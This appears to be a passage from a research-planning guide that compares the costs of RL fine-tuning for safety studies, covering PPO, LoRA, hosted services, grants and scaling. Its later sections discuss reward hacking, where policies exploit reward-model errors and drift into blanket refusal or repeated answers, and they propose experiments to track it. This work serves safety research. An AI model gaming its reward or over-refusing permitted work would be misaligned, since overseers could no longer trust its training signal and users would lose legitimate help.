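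Full PPO also needs disk space. To resume training after a crash, the software has to save the 32-bit weights and optimizer data for both the policy and the critic, which take up 192 GB for two 8-billion-parameter models. Storing one checkpoint on Runpod's standard network storage costs about \$13 a month. Two sets of rank-16 adapters need only 1 GB.

A team with eight cards could run eight LoRA experiments at once, one per card, instead of using all eight for PPO. That would let it finish all the trials and seeds of a DPO project within a day. For many safety questions, those extra runs would be more useful than moving from adapters to full training.

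### Hosted training

A team can also pay for training by the token instead of renting GPUs. Tinker, a service from Thinking Machines Lab, runs the model on the company's machines while the user's code supplies the data, rewards and training loop. The company's *Models & Pricing* lists Qwen3-8B, per million tokens, at \$0.195 for reading prompts, \$0.60 for generating text and \$0.44 for training.

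Take a critic-free run of 300 steps with 512 responses per step, 200-token prompts and 256-token responses:

| Part of the run | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reading prompts | 31 million | \$6 |
| Generating responses | 39 million | \$24 |
| Training | 70 million | \$31 |
| Total | | \$60 |

The entries don't add up exactly because of rounding. Running the reference model for a KL penalty adds \$31 if the team does it through the training client, because the service charges the training price even though no update takes place. The team also has to run its own reward model, which would take about three hours and \$7 on a rented A100.

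Tinker, Thinking Machines Lab's training service, trains only LoRA adapters, and users can download the trained weights. The company's *Loss Functions* lists built-in losses for SFT and several kinds of reinforcement learning. Users can also write their own loss based on token probabilities, which is all that DPO needs. However, the built-in "ppo" loss provides only PPO's clipping. Users compute the advantages themselves, and the company's main examples do this by comparing responses in a group, as GRPO does. A team that wants a critic would have to supply one. The interface also doesn't support methods that change activations during training, such as switching off the neurons most involved in refusal.

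A team is also limited to the models the service offers. The service retired all its Llama models in June 2026, along with Qwen3-8B-Base. A team that wants to replicate a study on Llama 3.1 8B, or finish one it started on the service, needs its own GPUs.

Fireworks AI offers a similar service. It supports LoRA or full training for SFT and DPO, as well as reinforcement learning with custom rewards and losses. It bills separately for the training machine and the machine that generates responses, so a team has to release both.

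### Grants and public programmes

Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* describes grants of up to \$50,000 in Tinker credits for research on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The maximum grant would pay for more than 500 of the short runs above, at \$91 per run with a KL penalty. The suggested topics include reward hacking and safety training that survives further fine-tuning.

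Under Thinking Machines Lab's *SAFETY RESEARCH GRANT PROGRAM TERMS & CONDITIONS* (2026), unused credits expire after 12 months, published work must have an open licence, and the company receives a permanent licence to use it. Researchers also need written approval before they publish anything that mentions the company or that uses or is based on its materials. The terms count parts of the company's services as materials, so this requirement could cover almost any paper based on Tinker runs. A team that expects to criticise the company's own models should settle the question of approval before accepting the grant. The grant does not pay university overheads, and most government employees can't apply.

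Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker* announcement describes a separate university programme that gives classes \$250 in credits per student, enough for two or three runs with a KL penalty.

Public computing gives users more control. In the United States, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation launched as a pilot in 2024, provides computing time to researchers and teachers who apply. On a shared research cluster, a team can usually run any training code, including full PPO with a critic. However, jobs often wait in a queue and stop at a time limit, so the code has to save its progress and resume reliably.

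### Questions that need reinforcement learning

Many safety questions can be answered without reinforcement learning. To find out whether a refusal dataset causes over-refusal, a team can train a model on it with SFT or DPO and test the result. The Portuguese project tested the effect of its data mix with six short SFT runs. A team can also use models trained on a small budget to compare offline losses, test jailbreaks and test the effects of later fine-tuning.

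Reward hacking is different because the policy has to find the reward model's errors itself. A fixed dataset can show that a reward model overrates polite refusals, but not whether a policy would learn to exploit this, how quickly the behavior would spread or which other errors the policy would find. Thinking Machines Lab lists several such questions as open, including when reward hacking emerges, how it changes with stronger optimization and whether early signs can predict it.

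A partial substitute is to generate $N$ responses to each prompt and keep the one with the highest reward. This needs no training at all. A response that scores above a share $u$ of the model's responses becomes $Nu^{N-1}$ times as likely. If no scores tie, averaging the logarithm of that factor over the kept responses gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

The divergence is 1.2 for 8 responses per prompt, 3.2 for 64 and 5.9 for 1,000. Reading the winning responses can therefore reveal the errors that a policy would exploit early in training. But a divergence of 10 would take about 60,000 responses per prompt. Reinforcement learning can reach that divergence without generating more responses per step, because each update builds on the last.

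Small studies have already produced reward hacking. Haldar and colleagues saw apparent blanket refusal after GRPO training on one H200 GPU, and Santacroce and colleagues saw repeated answers after PPO training on models with up to 7 billion parameters. Both studies compared algorithms, so they provide little evidence of how the behaviour developed. A team studying its development would save checkpoints of the policy regularly and track over-refusal, repetition and response length alongside the reward.

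It would also need a second reward model to check the first. A team could repeat the split-data experiment that Lambert recounts, in which the second model's scores stopped improving after about 150,000 training samples. The one-card project above generates only 19,200 responses per run, so it could easily end before the effect appeared, and finding no reward hacking would be weak evidence that longer runs are free of it. The eight-card project generates 153,600. Doubling the length of that run would cost about \$260 and let the team see what happens after the 150,000 mark. The threshold could be quite different for another model or dataset, so even the longer run might miss it.

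A team also needs to run PPO to answer questions about the method itself, such as whether its safety training survives later fine-tuning better than DPO's. The team could train copies of the same model with each method on the same preference data, fine-tune both on a few harmful examples and measure how quickly they start to comply with harmful requests. By the estimates above, the PPO half would cost about \$1,100 and the DPO half much less.

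### Do results on small models carry over to larger ones?

Results on small models have often predicted which method will do better on larger ones, but not by how much. Haldar and colleagues found that BCO was the most robust, DPO second and GRPO last at both 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. All seven models, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, gave fewer harmful answers after training with ThinkSafe than after training on SafeChain.

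Other results changed with model size. LoRA-PPO did better than Hydra-PPO at 1.3 billion parameters but worse at 7 billion. GRPO increased harmful answers on Qwen3-4B but reduced them on Qwen3-8B. The DPO curriculum made almost no difference at 1.7 billion parameters but a large one at 8 billion, so a team testing only the smaller model would probably have abandoned it. Tests on the smallest models can also overstate a problem. In the steering comparison, DPO raised over-refusal sharply at 1.5 billion parameters but not, on average, at 8 and 14 billion.

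These comparisons stop at 14 billion parameters, far below the largest open models. The clearest comparison with a larger model is Constitutional AI, which worked at 52 billion parameters but led to repetitive text in Zhang's replication at 8 billion. The algorithm and data also differed, so size may not be the reason. In theory, reward hacking could get worse or better with size, because a more capable policy may find more of the reward model's errors, but a larger reward model may have fewer of them.

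Thinking Machines Lab treats it as an open question whether reward hacking and the loss of safeguards at larger training budgets can be predicted from small ones. It cites earlier work on forecasting rare behaviours as a sign that some forecasts may be possible.

A team can test some of this directly. At Tinker's prices, the short critic-free run above would cost \$101 on Qwen3.5-4B, \$143 on Qwen3.5-9B and \$808 on Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which has 397 billion parameters but uses only 17 billion for each token. The largest model also has a different architecture, so comparing it with the other two wouldn't isolate the effect of size. A team could develop its method on the 9-billion-parameter model, then run it three times on the largest for about \$2,400.
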